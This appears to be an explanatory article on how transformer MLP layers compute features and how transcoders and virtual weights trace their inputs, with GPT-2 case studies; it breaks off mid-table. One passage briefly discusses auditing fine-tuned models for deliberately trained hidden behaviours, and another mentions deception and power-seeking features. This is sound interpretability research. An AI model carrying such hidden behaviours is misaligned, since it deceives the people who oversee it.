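# How MLP layers in language models build abstract concepts from word-level features, and how well their inputs can be traced

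## What an MLP layer adds to the words it receives

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a model does by working out what these layers compute, which has proved difficult for MLP layers. They can often show that a fact about the text, such as that a semicolon is inside a citation, can be read from the model's internal state after an MLP layer but not before it, but it is harder to find out what information the layer used to compute that fact.

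### Inside the layer

At each token position a transformer holds a running vector, the residual stream. It starts out as the token's embedding, a learned vector that is the same wherever the token occurs, and every layer adds its output to it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write this as two additions. Without the layer index, they are:

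$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h\big(x_{\text{pre}}^{(t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(1:t)}\big)$$

$$x_{\text{next}}^{(t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(t)} + \text{MLP}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(t)}\big)$$

Here $t$ is the position and $h$ runs over the attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. The attention term depends on the streams at every position up to $t$, while the MLP term depends only on the stream at $t$. So before any MLP layer can respond to "Michael Jordan" as a name, an attention layer must already have copied something about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan".

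A plain MLP layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

Each row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$ make up one neuron. The neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its input weights, adds a bias, and applies a ReLU, which replaces a negative result with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies its fixed output vector by this activation and adds the product to the stream. Without the ReLU, the layer would reduce to a single matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, so it needs the ReLU to compute any nonlinear function of the stream.

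Most recent models use a gated version, which Noam Shazeer proposed for transformers in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). The commonest variant, SwiGLU, replaces the first matrix and the ReLU with a product of two readings of the input:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\big(\text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{in}}x\big), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Swish is a smooth curve close to ReLU, except that it dips a little below zero for negative inputs. PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), so gated layers are the normal case in practice even though most explanations (including much of what follows) use the plain one. The difference matters for tracing. A gated neuron has two input vectors instead of one, and, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding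 Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out, its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. The same neuron can add its output vector in one text and subtract it in another.

### Features of words and features of meaning

Interpretability researchers describe the contents of the residual stream as features. A feature is a direction in the stream, or a unit such as a neuron, whose activation tracks a property of the text that a person can describe.

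Many features are lexical, meaning that each responds to a particular token, often only in a certain kind of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) decomposed the MLP layer of a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. They called a large share of the features they found token-in-context features, such as "the" in mathematical prose or "<" in HTML. When the mathematical "the" feature is active, the model gives more probability to continuations such as "denominator". The number of these features surprised the researchers. One of their finer decompositions contained over a hundred that respond mainly to "the" in different settings. Where a coarse decomposition had a single "the" feature for mathematics, a finer one had a separate "the" feature for machine learning, which raises the probability of "dataset" and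 "classifier", and another feature for abstract algebra, which raises the probability of "quotient" and "subgroup".

An abstract feature responds to a meaning or a role across many different wordings. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) mentions features related to deception and power-seeking that researchers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and no single word would account for those. The usual view is that lexical features appear in the early layers and abstract ones in later layers. The *Primer* gives modest evidence for this. Interventions on the residual stream flip the sentiment of a model's output most effectively in the middle layers, which suggests that the model represents sentiment most clearly there.

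Whether a feature is lexical or abstract doesn't determine whether an MLP layer had to compute it. A feature for "the" in mathematical prose is highly lexical, but to compute it, a model must combine the embedding of "the" with a general signal that the text is mathematical. Bricken and colleagues suggest that such features are so common because MLP layers are well suited to combining any number of conditions at one position.

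### A neuron for Michael Jordan

A hypothetical example shows what a neuron needs to combine two conditions. Suppose that at the end of a name, the residual stream's value along one direction is 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and its value along a second direction is 1 if the surname is Jordan and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that a plain neuron has a weight of 1 on each direction and a bias of −1.5.

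| Name | Michael | Jordan | Sum with bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Michael Smith | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Keith Jordan | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Keith Smith | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |

The neuron fires for the two names together and for neither alone. It computes a logical AND.

No linear function of the input, $\alpha m + \beta j + \gamma$, can produce the last column, where $m$ and $j$ are the values for Michael and Jordan. For any constants, such a function gives the same total, $\alpha + \beta + 2\gamma$, for the first and fourth rows as for the second and third. The neuron's activations add up to 0.5 for the first pair of rows and 0 for the second. In a 2023 series of posts on how models recall facts, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind measured this difference as the "non-linear excess", which is the average activation when both words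 are present, minus the averages for each word alone, plus the average for neither. It is zero for anything linear, positive for an AND and negative for an OR. For the neuron in the table, it is 0.5.

There is a catch. A linear reading followed by a cutoff can pick out Michael Jordan perfectly well: add the two inputs and check whether the total exceeds 1.5. If a cutoff counts as part of the reading, a single AND isn't really out of reach. Google DeepMind's posts contain a better test case. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, and a model should be able to register this without concluding the same of anyone called Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. Any linear score for the four names satisfies

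$$s(\text{Michael Jordan}) + s(\text{Tim Duncan}) = s(\text{Michael Duncan}) + s(\text{Tim Jordan}),$$

since both sides contain the same four words. If the two real players both score above the cutoff, then at least one of the made-up ones does too. Two AND neurons solve the problem, one for each player, both with the same output vector for "plays basketball". After the layer, the four names have 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 along that vector, and any cutoff between 0 and 0.5 sorts them.

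"Plays basketball" is then a newly computed feature, one that the layer's nonlinearity creates and that nobody could have read linearly from the layer's input. (A gated neuron gets to an AND even more directly. With its gate weight on Michael and its other input weight on Jordan it outputs Swish(1) × 1, about 0.73, for the full name and zero for either half, with no bias at all.)

Much of an MLP layer's output is not new in this sense. A feature already in the residual stream stays there unless some layer cancels it, and a neuron can detect a direction and add more of the same. Gerstner and Schütze looked for such neurons in 12 models by comparing each neuron's input and output weights. "Enrichment" neurons, whose output vector points roughly the same way as what they detect, dominate the early-middle layers. "Orthogonal output" neurons write in a direction unrelated to either of their inputs.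 The weights don't settle whether enrichment neurons only amplify existing features or also make new ones. The study puts two vectors in the same class once their cosine similarity passes 0.5, and Gerstner and Schütze note that a neuron that detects Ireland and writes Dublin could look much like an enrichment neuron.

A similar problem affects sorting features by where they first appear. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) matches each feature after a layer to the most similar features before the layer and in the attention and MLP outputs. If the only close match is in the MLP or attention output, the paper calls the feature possibly "newborn". In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, features that come from the MLP output alone are more common around layer 18 and become rarer after it. This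 helps map where features appear, but a purely linear layer could copy "Michael" into a previously unused direction, and the copy would count as newborn although it carries no new information.

### Testing with probes

A more direct test uses linear probes, which are linear classifiers that predict a property of the text from the residual stream at some point in the model. If a probe does badly on the stream before an MLP layer and well on the stream after it, and attention has contributed nothing in between, the layer has made the property linearly readable.

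Google DeepMind's team ran this test on Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, with 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. After the first two layers, attention had already gathered the parts of each name at the last name token, but the athlete's sport was still hard to read linearly. By layer 6 (counting from zero), a probe could read it with about 90% accuracy. Replacing the output of every attention head from layer 2 onwards with its average did only slight damage, so the MLP layers in between must be mainly responsible for making the sport readable. The team derived the probe from the weights of an attention head that later carries the sport to the end of the prompt, rather than fitting it to the athletes' names, so it is much less likely to score well by accident.

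The probe result is good evidence that something new appears between layers 2 and 6, but weaker evidence about any single layer. When the team trained new probes after each layer and tested them on held-out athletes, accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with a marked step between layers 4 and 5. A layer that only strengthens a faint signal will also raise a probe's accuracy, so a small rise at an intermediate layer could come from either amplification or new computation.

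A probe might also succeed on a random network. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes and several other interpretability methods can produce plausible-looking explanations of untrained networks. Even random neurons in an MLP layer transform the input nonlinearly, which can make combinations of words easier to tell apart, and a probe can use this to classify the names it was trained on. This shouldn't help much with names the probe has never seen, because nothing in a random layer links a name to a sport. Testing the probe on the held-back athletes is therefore an important part of the experiment.

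### Mixed neurons and learned dictionaries

Probes only find properties that someone has thought to look for. Listing everything an MLP layer represents by studying its neurons proved difficult early on, because many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their small model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

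The leading explanation for polysemanticity has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions or neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. This can work if only a few features are active at once, so they seldom interfere. But polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a small example with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely situations, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires for only one situation, the model predicts that situation's token with certainty and otherwise assigns equal probability to the other three, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The model therefore does better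 when the neuron responds to two situations, even though it isn't using superposition. How mixed the neurons in large models are is disputed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one 2025 model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

The standard response to mixed neurons has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that learns a dictionary of features from the first one's activations. For an activation vector $x$ it computes

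$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad x \approx b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

The $f_i$ are the feature activations and each $d_i$ is the fixed direction of one feature. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total feature activation, and the penalty pushes most features to zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from their 512 neurons. One feature fires on Arabic script, which accounts for 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. No single neuron corresponds to this feature, and the neuron that tracks it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

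When the researchers replaced the layer's real activations with the reconstruction from a 4,096-feature dictionary, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides. They also trained a dictionary on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. This dictionary also contained many features for single tokens, such as "file" or the full stop, but the researchers could make little sense of the rest. A feature that fires on one word everywhere is therefore weak evidence of what a model has learned, compared with one that depends on context.

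### From one side of the layer to the other

An SAE trained on the residual stream before an MLP layer gives a list of input features, and another trained on the layer's output gives a list of output features, but neither shows how the layer turns the input features into the output features. Each SAE feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a single output feature can depend on most of the layer's neurons.

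Dunefsky and colleagues use an example about surnames to illustrate the limits of measuring a connection on a single text. Suppose a researcher wants to know what produces some feature after the MLP layer. On one text, the researcher changes the features before the layer one at a time and finds that a feature for Polish surnames matters. Because the experiment covers only that text, it can't show whether English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether the later feature stays inactive on some texts where the Polish-surname feature is active.

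Gradients don't solve this problem, because they also change with the text. A common way to credit an earlier feature $z$ for a later one $z'$ is to multiply its activation by the derivative, $z\,\partial z'/\partial z$. In the Michael Jordan neuron, the derivative with respect to Michael is 1 when both names are present and 0 for Michael Smith. If the bias of −1.5 is removed, either name alone makes the neuron fire, but the derivatives on "Michael Jordan" are still 1 and 1. Both versions of the neuron therefore give each name the same credit on that text, even though one fires only when both names are present and the other fires for either. Averaging over many texts helps show the general pattern, but not what mattered in a particular text. Dunefsky and colleagues propose replacing the MLP layer with a transcoder, a wide and sparsely active substitute that learns to reproduce the layer's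 output from its input, so that the connections between features become fixed numbers.

Researchers using any such method need to establish first whether the inputs it traces are the ones the original model uses. A substitute network can match a layer's output while computing it in a different way, and a trace that makes sense to a human reader may be wrong.

The second question is whether tracing could reveal a goal forming inside a model. A goal would presumably show up as something abstract that is active across many differently worded situations and pushes the model's choices in a consistent direction. Knowing its inputs would help distinguish a goal from a feature that only fires on text about goals. But a goal forms during training, and a trace describes a single set of weights, so seeing a goal form requires comparing a model with earlier versions of itself. Shone and Dunlap (2026)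 make a similar comparison in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They compare the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the models they started from, and find that the neurons help an auditor discover hidden behaviours. Researchers had deliberately trained those behaviours into the models, so there was something definite to find.

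## Reading a feature's inputs from the weights

A transcoder imitates one MLP layer in a form that researchers can take apart. Others had suggested such a network before 2024, but Dunefsky and colleagues were among the first to study it closely and to trace features with it. For an input $x$ to the layer, the transcoder computes

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

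These are the equations of a plain MLP layer with different letters. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector of one feature, the direction it reads from, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector, the direction it writes to. The entry $z_i$ is the feature's activation. The difference from a real MLP layer lies in the width and in how little of it is active at once. GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019, has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. Its transcoders have 24,576 features each. The training loss is

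$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x)\rVert_1.$$

The second term is the sparsity penalty familiar from SAEs, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the training gives up for it.

A transcoder is trained to predict the layer's output, whereas an SAE is trained to reconstruct its own input. When an SAE is trained on the layer's output, its encoder and decoder both work with that output. A transcoder feature's encoder reads the layer's input and its decoder writes to the layer's output, with a single ReLU in between. The transcoder has this structure even when the layer is gated, as in Google's Gemma 2. A gated layer multiplies two weighted sums of its input, so the transcoder has to approximate these products using features that each apply a threshold to one weighted sum.

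The change of target seems to do little harm. On three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs with the same number of active features, although Dunefsky and colleagues had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and then used it for both. They also rated 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which kind each was. They found 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, and another 8 of each possibly so. With samples of 50, a difference of three could easily be chance. The gap was larger for features that fired on a single token whatever the context, which made up 16 of the interpretable SAE features and 6 of the interpretable transcoder features. That makes sense, since this SAE described the layer's input, while the transcoder describes what the layer does with it.

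A transcoder is only an approximation. Dunefsky and colleagues judge it about as unfaithful to the model as an SAE, and warn that its error may contain key information. Researchers also dispute whether its features exist in the model, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many are essentially neurons. Some later transcoders write to several layers, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still uses the kind that replaces a single layer.

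### The attribution formula

Suppose that feature $i'$ of the transcoder in layer $l'$ is active at position $t$. Because it is active, its ReLU changes nothing, and its activation is simply

$$f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')} \cdot x_{\text{mid}}^{(l',t)} + b_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')}.$$

The stream $x_{\text{mid}}$ is the sum of the token's embedding and the output of every earlier layer, so the dot product splits into one term for each of them. The term for the MLP layer in an earlier layer $l$ is $f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')} \cdot \text{MLP}^{(l)}(x)$. Replacing that layer by its transcoder, and leaving out the constant from the decoder bias, gives

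$$f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')} \cdot \text{MLP}^{(l)}(x) \approx \sum_i z^{(l,i)}(x)\,\big(f_{\text{dec}}^{(l,i)} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')}\big).$$

Each term of the sum is one earlier feature's input attribution, which is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. This dot product, called the virtual weight, depends only on the trained weights, so only the activation changes with the text.

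The later feature's virtual weights show whether English surnames connect to it as well as Polish ones, even if no text at hand contains an English surname. The formula is still activation times derivative, as in the gradient method, but the derivative is now a fixed number whenever the later feature is active.

GPT-2 rescales the stream before each layer by an amount that varies with the text. Dunefsky and colleagues measure this scale on the text in question and treat it as a constant. All the direct inputs to a feature at one position are rescaled by the same amount, so the rescaling doesn't change which of them matters most there.

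Inputs from other positions have to come through attention. A head gives each earlier position $s$ a score, which determines how much it copies from there, and multiplies what it copies by a fixed matrix $W_{\text{OV}}$. The contribution of position $s$ through head $h$ of layer $l$ is then

$$\text{score}^{(l,h)}(t,s)\;\Big(\big(W_{\text{OV}}^{(l,h)}\big)^{\!\top} f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')}\Big) \cdot x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,s)}.$$

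The vector in the large brackets is the later feature's encoder vector carried back through the head. It works like an encoder vector at the source position, and its dot products with earlier decoder vectors give virtual weights that run through the head. The attention scores also depend on the stream, in a very nonlinear way, but the method takes them as given, so it can show that a head copied a year to the semicolon's position but not why the head attended to the year.

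Tracing has to end at words, so Dunefsky and colleagues compute a feature's "de-embedding", the vector $W_E^\top f_{\text{enc}}$, where the columns of $W_E$ are the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary. The vector contains one number per token, which measures how strongly that token's embedding alone pushes up the feature's activation. For one feature in GPT-2's first MLP layer, the top five tokens are "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature seems to detect mostly Polish surnames.

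To trace a whole circuit on a given text, a greedy search combines these pieces:

1. Start from the active feature and compute the attribution of every earlier transcoder feature, of every attention head at every source position, and of the token embedding.
2. Keep the $N$ largest contributions and drop the rest.
3. Replace the vector being explained. For a transcoder feature that contributed, the new vector is its encoder vector multiplied by the virtual weight just used. For a head, it is the carried-back vector times the attention score.
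4. Repeat for a set number of rounds, then merge the resulting paths into one graph, counting shared stretches once.

The third step doesn't work with an SAE on the layer's output, because its features have no encoder vector at the layer's input to continue from. The second step is the weak point, since a feature that depends on forty small contributions could lose most of them in the first round.

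### The same weights can mean "all" or "any"

Fixed weights don't solve the other problem with gradients, that the Michael Jordan neuron gives each name the same credit whether it needs both names or only one. Suppose that a later feature has three inputs, which have these activations on some text:

| Earlier feature | Activation | Virtual weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semicolon | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
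| Surname | 2 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Year | 5 | 0.4 | 2 |

The attributions add up to 6. The later feature's encoder bias acts as a threshold, and the table below gives the feature's activation for three possible biases.

| Inputs present | Sum | Bias −5 | Bias −3 | Bias −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Any two | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Any one | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

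With a bias of −5, the feature fires only when all three inputs are active. With −3 it needs at least two, and with −1 any one is enough. The virtual weights are identical in all three cases, so they can't distinguish a feature that detects semicolons in citations from one that fires on every semicolon, surname and year.

The bias is fixed, but it isn't enough to determine how the inputs combine, because everything else in the stream at that position also adds to or subtracts from the sum. This moves the effective threshold from text to text. The strength of the inputs also matters. If the surname feature has an activation of 4 instead of 2, it contributes 4, and with a bias of −5 the semicolon and the surname are enough without a year. Finding the rule of combination requires removing inputs, one at a time and together, and checking when the feature stops activating.

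### Guessing a feature without seeing its text

The usual way to interpret a feature is to look at the texts that activate it most. Someone who has seen these texts will tend to find a circuit that fits them and overlook connections that don't. To avoid this, Dunefsky and colleagues did nine "blind case studies" on randomly chosen transcoder features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small (counting from zero). They weren't allowed to see the tokens of any prompt and could refer to them only by number. They could compute activations and circuits on those hidden prompts and use anything that depends on weights alone, including de-embeddings. They looked at the texts only after settling on a guess.

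Their main example is feature 355. From 12,800 prompts, they picked one where the feature's activation was 11.91 at token 37, and ran the greedy search on it. The search pointed to token 37 itself and to tokens 31, 35 and 36.

At token 37, two layer-0 features whose top de-embeddings were variants of a semicolon contributed strongly. A layer-6 feature also contributed, and its largest virtual weights from layer 0 came from the same two features. Token 36 contributed through a feature with top de-embeddings such as 1973 and 1971, and token 31 through one for an opening bracket. At token 35, the search found another layer-6 feature, whose two strongest inputs from layer 0 were a feature for pieces of Eastern European surnames ("kowski", "chenko") and one for English surnames ("Burnett", "Hawkins"). So this was a general surname feature, and the virtual weights showed its English input even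 if the prompt contained no English name.

The hidden text therefore seemed to contain an opening bracket, then a surname, a year and a semicolon. A second prompt showed a similar pattern, but the year came through a different attention head, and there was also a weaker input from a feature for "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". Dunefsky and colleagues guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons in academic citations. The texts that activated it most confirmed this, and the first prompt contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

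It was still unclear how the inputs combine. Another of the top texts was "Res. 15, 241–247; 1978)", where the year comes after the semicolon. GPT-2 doesn't have access to later tokens, so that year can't have helped activate the feature. This suggests that brackets, surnames and years are partly interchangeable signs of a citation, and that the feature probably doesn't need all of them, only enough.

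The investigators did test one possible input directly. Many of the top texts have a comma before the year, but the search never found a comma feature. On a short citation, the traced feature's activation in the original model was 12.48 with the comma and 12.13 without it, so omitting the comma was correct. When the investigators replaced all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders, these values fell to 4.86 and 4.91. The comma still hardly mattered, but the replacement removed more than half of the activation that the trace was supposed to explain.

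The appendix lists how all nine studies went:

| Feature | Guess from the circuit | What the texts showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355 | Semicolons in academic citations | The same | Success |
| 1447 | The single token "All" | The same | Success |
| 6569 | Telling or saying something in an interview | The same | Success |
| 4911 | "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | The same | Success |
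| 6414 | Largely uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic | The same | Success |
| 235 | Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| 2725 | Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal language | The same, in any kind of text | Mostly a success |
| 479 | Phrases like "with a total estimated" | A broader feature of the local context | Failure |
| 9030 | "Biology" as a subject of study | Scientific subjects, including chemistry and economics | Failure |

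Seven of the nine studies, all but those of features 355 and 235, followed a stricter rule that let the investigators use layer-0 features only through the weights, without knowing which were active. Layer-0 features mostly stand for single tokens, so knowing which ones are active on a prompt nearly reveals the prompt.

Five successes out of nine is a good result for blind guesses, but the investigators graded the guesses themselves. Two of the five also show little about how an MLP layer combines words. Feature 1447 responds to one word, and feature 6414 counts as a success only because the investigators correctly predicted that it would be muddled. The citation, interview and "although" features are better evidence.

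Both failed guesses were too narrow. For feature 479, most of the contributions came from earlier tokens through attention, and the guess matched many of the strongest examples but few of the weaker ones. The biology guess missed the neighbouring sciences, a kind of mistake that virtual weights ought to prevent. But a researcher still has to choose which of many connections to follow, and the prompts with the feature's strongest activations affect that choice.

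Feature 235 exposed a problem in the transcoders themselves. The search pointed to a layer-7 feature with strong connections from "caught", "captured" and "catch", hence the guess about synonyms. But the top texts contained only forms of "caught", and always as a participle, as in "He was caught". The investigators compared this with "He caught the ball":

| Sentence | Original model | Earlier MLP layers replaced by transcoders |
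|---|---|---|
| He was caught | 19.97 | 16.45 |
| He caught the ball | 0.81 | 9.00 |

The original model separates the two uses by a factor of almost 25, but the substitute transcoders separate them by a factor of less than 2. The distinction depends on the word's context, and the transcoders lose most of it, so a trace through them can't recover it. When the investigators looked, they found only mild contributions from features for "was".

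### Years later than 1737

Another test is to apply the method to a behaviour that others have already analysed. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small continues with a two-digit number that is usually larger than 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this behaviour in 2023 and found that the MLP in layer 10 is important for it.

Dunefsky and colleagues ran all 100 prompts of this form, from 1700 to 1799, and looked at the layer-10 transcoder features whose activations varied most between them. On these prompts, these features' main inputs came through one attention head in layer 9, from layer-0 features that de-embed to two-digit numbers. The researchers then ranked the connections through that head by virtual weight alone, without using the prompts, and two-digit numbers were again among the top tokens. This is unlikely to be luck, because only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens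 in GPT-2's vocabulary are two-digit numbers. This result is the paper's clearest case of the weights alone giving the right inputs.

To see how the features use the year, the investigators multiplied each feature's decoder vector by the model's output matrix, which gives the feature's direct effect on the score, or logit, of each possible next token. The three most variable features each respond to a certain range of years, raising the logits of later years and lowering those of earlier ones. A few features with overlapping ranges are enough to approximate "greater than" without subtracting or comparing digits.

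They then asked whether neurons would give an equally short description. They ranked the 100 most variable transcoder features and the 100 most variable neurons in layer 10, set all but the top $k$ to zero, and measured performance as

$$\sum_{y' > y} p_{y'} - \sum_{y' \le y} p_{y'},$$

the probability on correct years minus the probability on incorrect ones, averaged over the prompts. For fewer than 24 units, the transcoder did better than the neurons. A few features recovered most of the original model's performance, and it took many more neurons to reach the same level. The transcoder never quite matched the original.

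The transcoder's performance dropped sharply at the 24th feature, number 5315, which raises all the years about equally. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that this might explain the damage, but it can't fully explain it, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The feature may also write a large vector to the stream, so that the rescaling before the output shrinks the effect of the useful features. The transcoder keeps its advantage for longer with feature 5315 removed, but the researchers removed it after seeing the damage. Someone tracing an unfamiliar behaviour wouldn't have a known right answer to show them which feature to remove.

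### Describing features from weights alone

The case studies required slow manual work for each feature. Some later methods automate the part of that work that needs no text and apply it to every feature in a model.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) interpret SAE features from the weights. They multiply each feature's encoder vector by the token embeddings, as in a de-embedding, to see which tokens should activate it. They multiply its decoder vector by the output matrix to see which tokens it promotes, and by the query and key matrices of the next attention layer to see how it affects where the model attends. The method doesn't need a dataset or a second language model to write descriptions.

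A feature counts as semantic, on the input or the output side, if its tokens pass three tests. The top ten must be similar in spelling and have similar embeddings, and the scores must be concentrated on few tokens. Averaged over layers, the shares that pass are:

| Model | Output side | Input side |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.6% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 8.9% |

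The share of features that pass depends on the cutoffs, so this result doesn't show that weights explain a quarter of features. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median of one chosen layer, so half of that layer's features automatically pass each test. If the three tests were independent, 12.5% of the layer would pass all three, and if they were identical, 50% would. Going from looser to stricter percentiles lowers the output-side share for Gemma-2-2B from 50.4% to 9.9%. The pattern across layers is more robust. In Llama, features tied to input tokens are common in the first layers and nearly absent after the first third of the model, while features tied to output tokens rise from almost none to over half in the last layer. Both Gemma models, which use one matrix for input and output tokens, have most of their semantic features at the two ends and the fewest in the middle.

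As a check, another language model judged whether the top tokens share one meaning. Its judgments agreed well with the three tests (Cohen's κ of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the sample left out the hard cases, because it contained only features that passed all three tests or failed all three.

Liu and Deng also removed features during real runs of the model. Removing a semantic feature changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with roughly 0.1 or less for a non-semantic feature active at the same place. This comparison is lenient because there was no particular reason to expect the non-semantic feature to affect that token. The pairs were also matched by decoder vector length but not by activation, and the text was chosen because the semantic feature peaks there. The result still supports the claims about what features write,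 but Liu and Deng acknowledge that removing a feature can't test what it reads. The evidence for what a feature reads, and so for where it comes from, rests on the token lists and the judge.

The same idea works on neurons. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split a neuron's weight vector into several directions that each stand out on a small set of tokens. To test the input side, they had a language model write 40 examples that fit a direction's description and 40 that didn't, and counted the direction as faithful if the neuron responded significantly more to the first set. Depending on the model and layer, 46% to 71% of directions passed, compared with 33% to 49% for directions from SAEs and 17% to 25% for a random baseline.

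These two methods connect a feature or neuron directly to words. For a feature that an MLP layer computes from other features, the chain of virtual weights is more informative. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) automates tracing this chain for transcoders with a method called WeightLens, which works from the first layer upwards. For each feature, WeightLens collects the tokens that stand out in its de-embedding and adds the tokens already found for any earlier feature with an unusually large virtual weight to it. It then runs each candidate token through the model on its own and keeps those that activate the feature.

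At least one token survived for 58.8% of transcoder features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The resulting descriptions were tested on roughly 250 features per layer of Gemma. They matched or beat descriptions written from the most activating texts on measures of whether text that fits the description activates the feature. They did worse on whether the feature stays inactive on other text, because WeightLens misses what a feature does in context.

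That weakness follows from the threshold problem. WeightLens keeps a token only if it activates the feature by itself, which works when "any of these" inputs is enough. If a feature needs two inputs together, neither passes the test alone, and WeightLens discards both. Feature 9607 in layer 3 of Gemma fires on plotting code that uses the Python library matplotlib, and it has a strong connection from a feature for "plots" and "plotted". Neither word activates it in isolation, so the method drops the connection and describes the feature by the token "receptor", which also activates it. The problem is worst in the middle layers. In layer 12, most features depend heavily on context and few get a description. An MLP layer is most needed for features that combine several conditions, so the shares above are probably lowest for the features most worth explaining.

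The check on single tokens is needed because many large weights have no effect, which researchers attribute to interference between features that share a small space. Feature 8684 in layer 20 of Gemma fires on variants of "all", but the top tokens in its de-embedding are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", and none of them activates it. The useful information is in an earlier feature, in layer 18, which has a very large virtual weight to this one and a de-embedding of "All", "all" and "ALL". A trace on the prompt "The team completed all" shows the same connection. One of the strongest connections to a feature about insect larvae that live on plants comes from a feature for questions and FAQ pages. That connection is meaningless, but this can't be determined from the size of its weight.

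## When large weights between features mean nothing

A feature for FAQ pages can have a strong connection to one for insect larvae just because a model's features share too few dimensions. They all write to and read from the residual stream, which has a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions, while a dictionary can contain thousands or even millions of features. Their vectors can't all be at right angles to each other, so many unrelated features have nonzero virtual weights between them. This would be true even if researchers had found exactly the right features.

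### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose a stream has only two dimensions but carries five unrelated features, whose vectors point to the corners of a pentagon. Suppose also that a later feature detects semicolons, and that its encoder vector equals the earlier semicolon feature's decoder vector.

| Earlier feature | Decoder vector | Virtual weight to the later semicolon feature |
|---|---|---|
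| Semicolon | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Insect larvae | (0.309, 0.951) | 0.309 |
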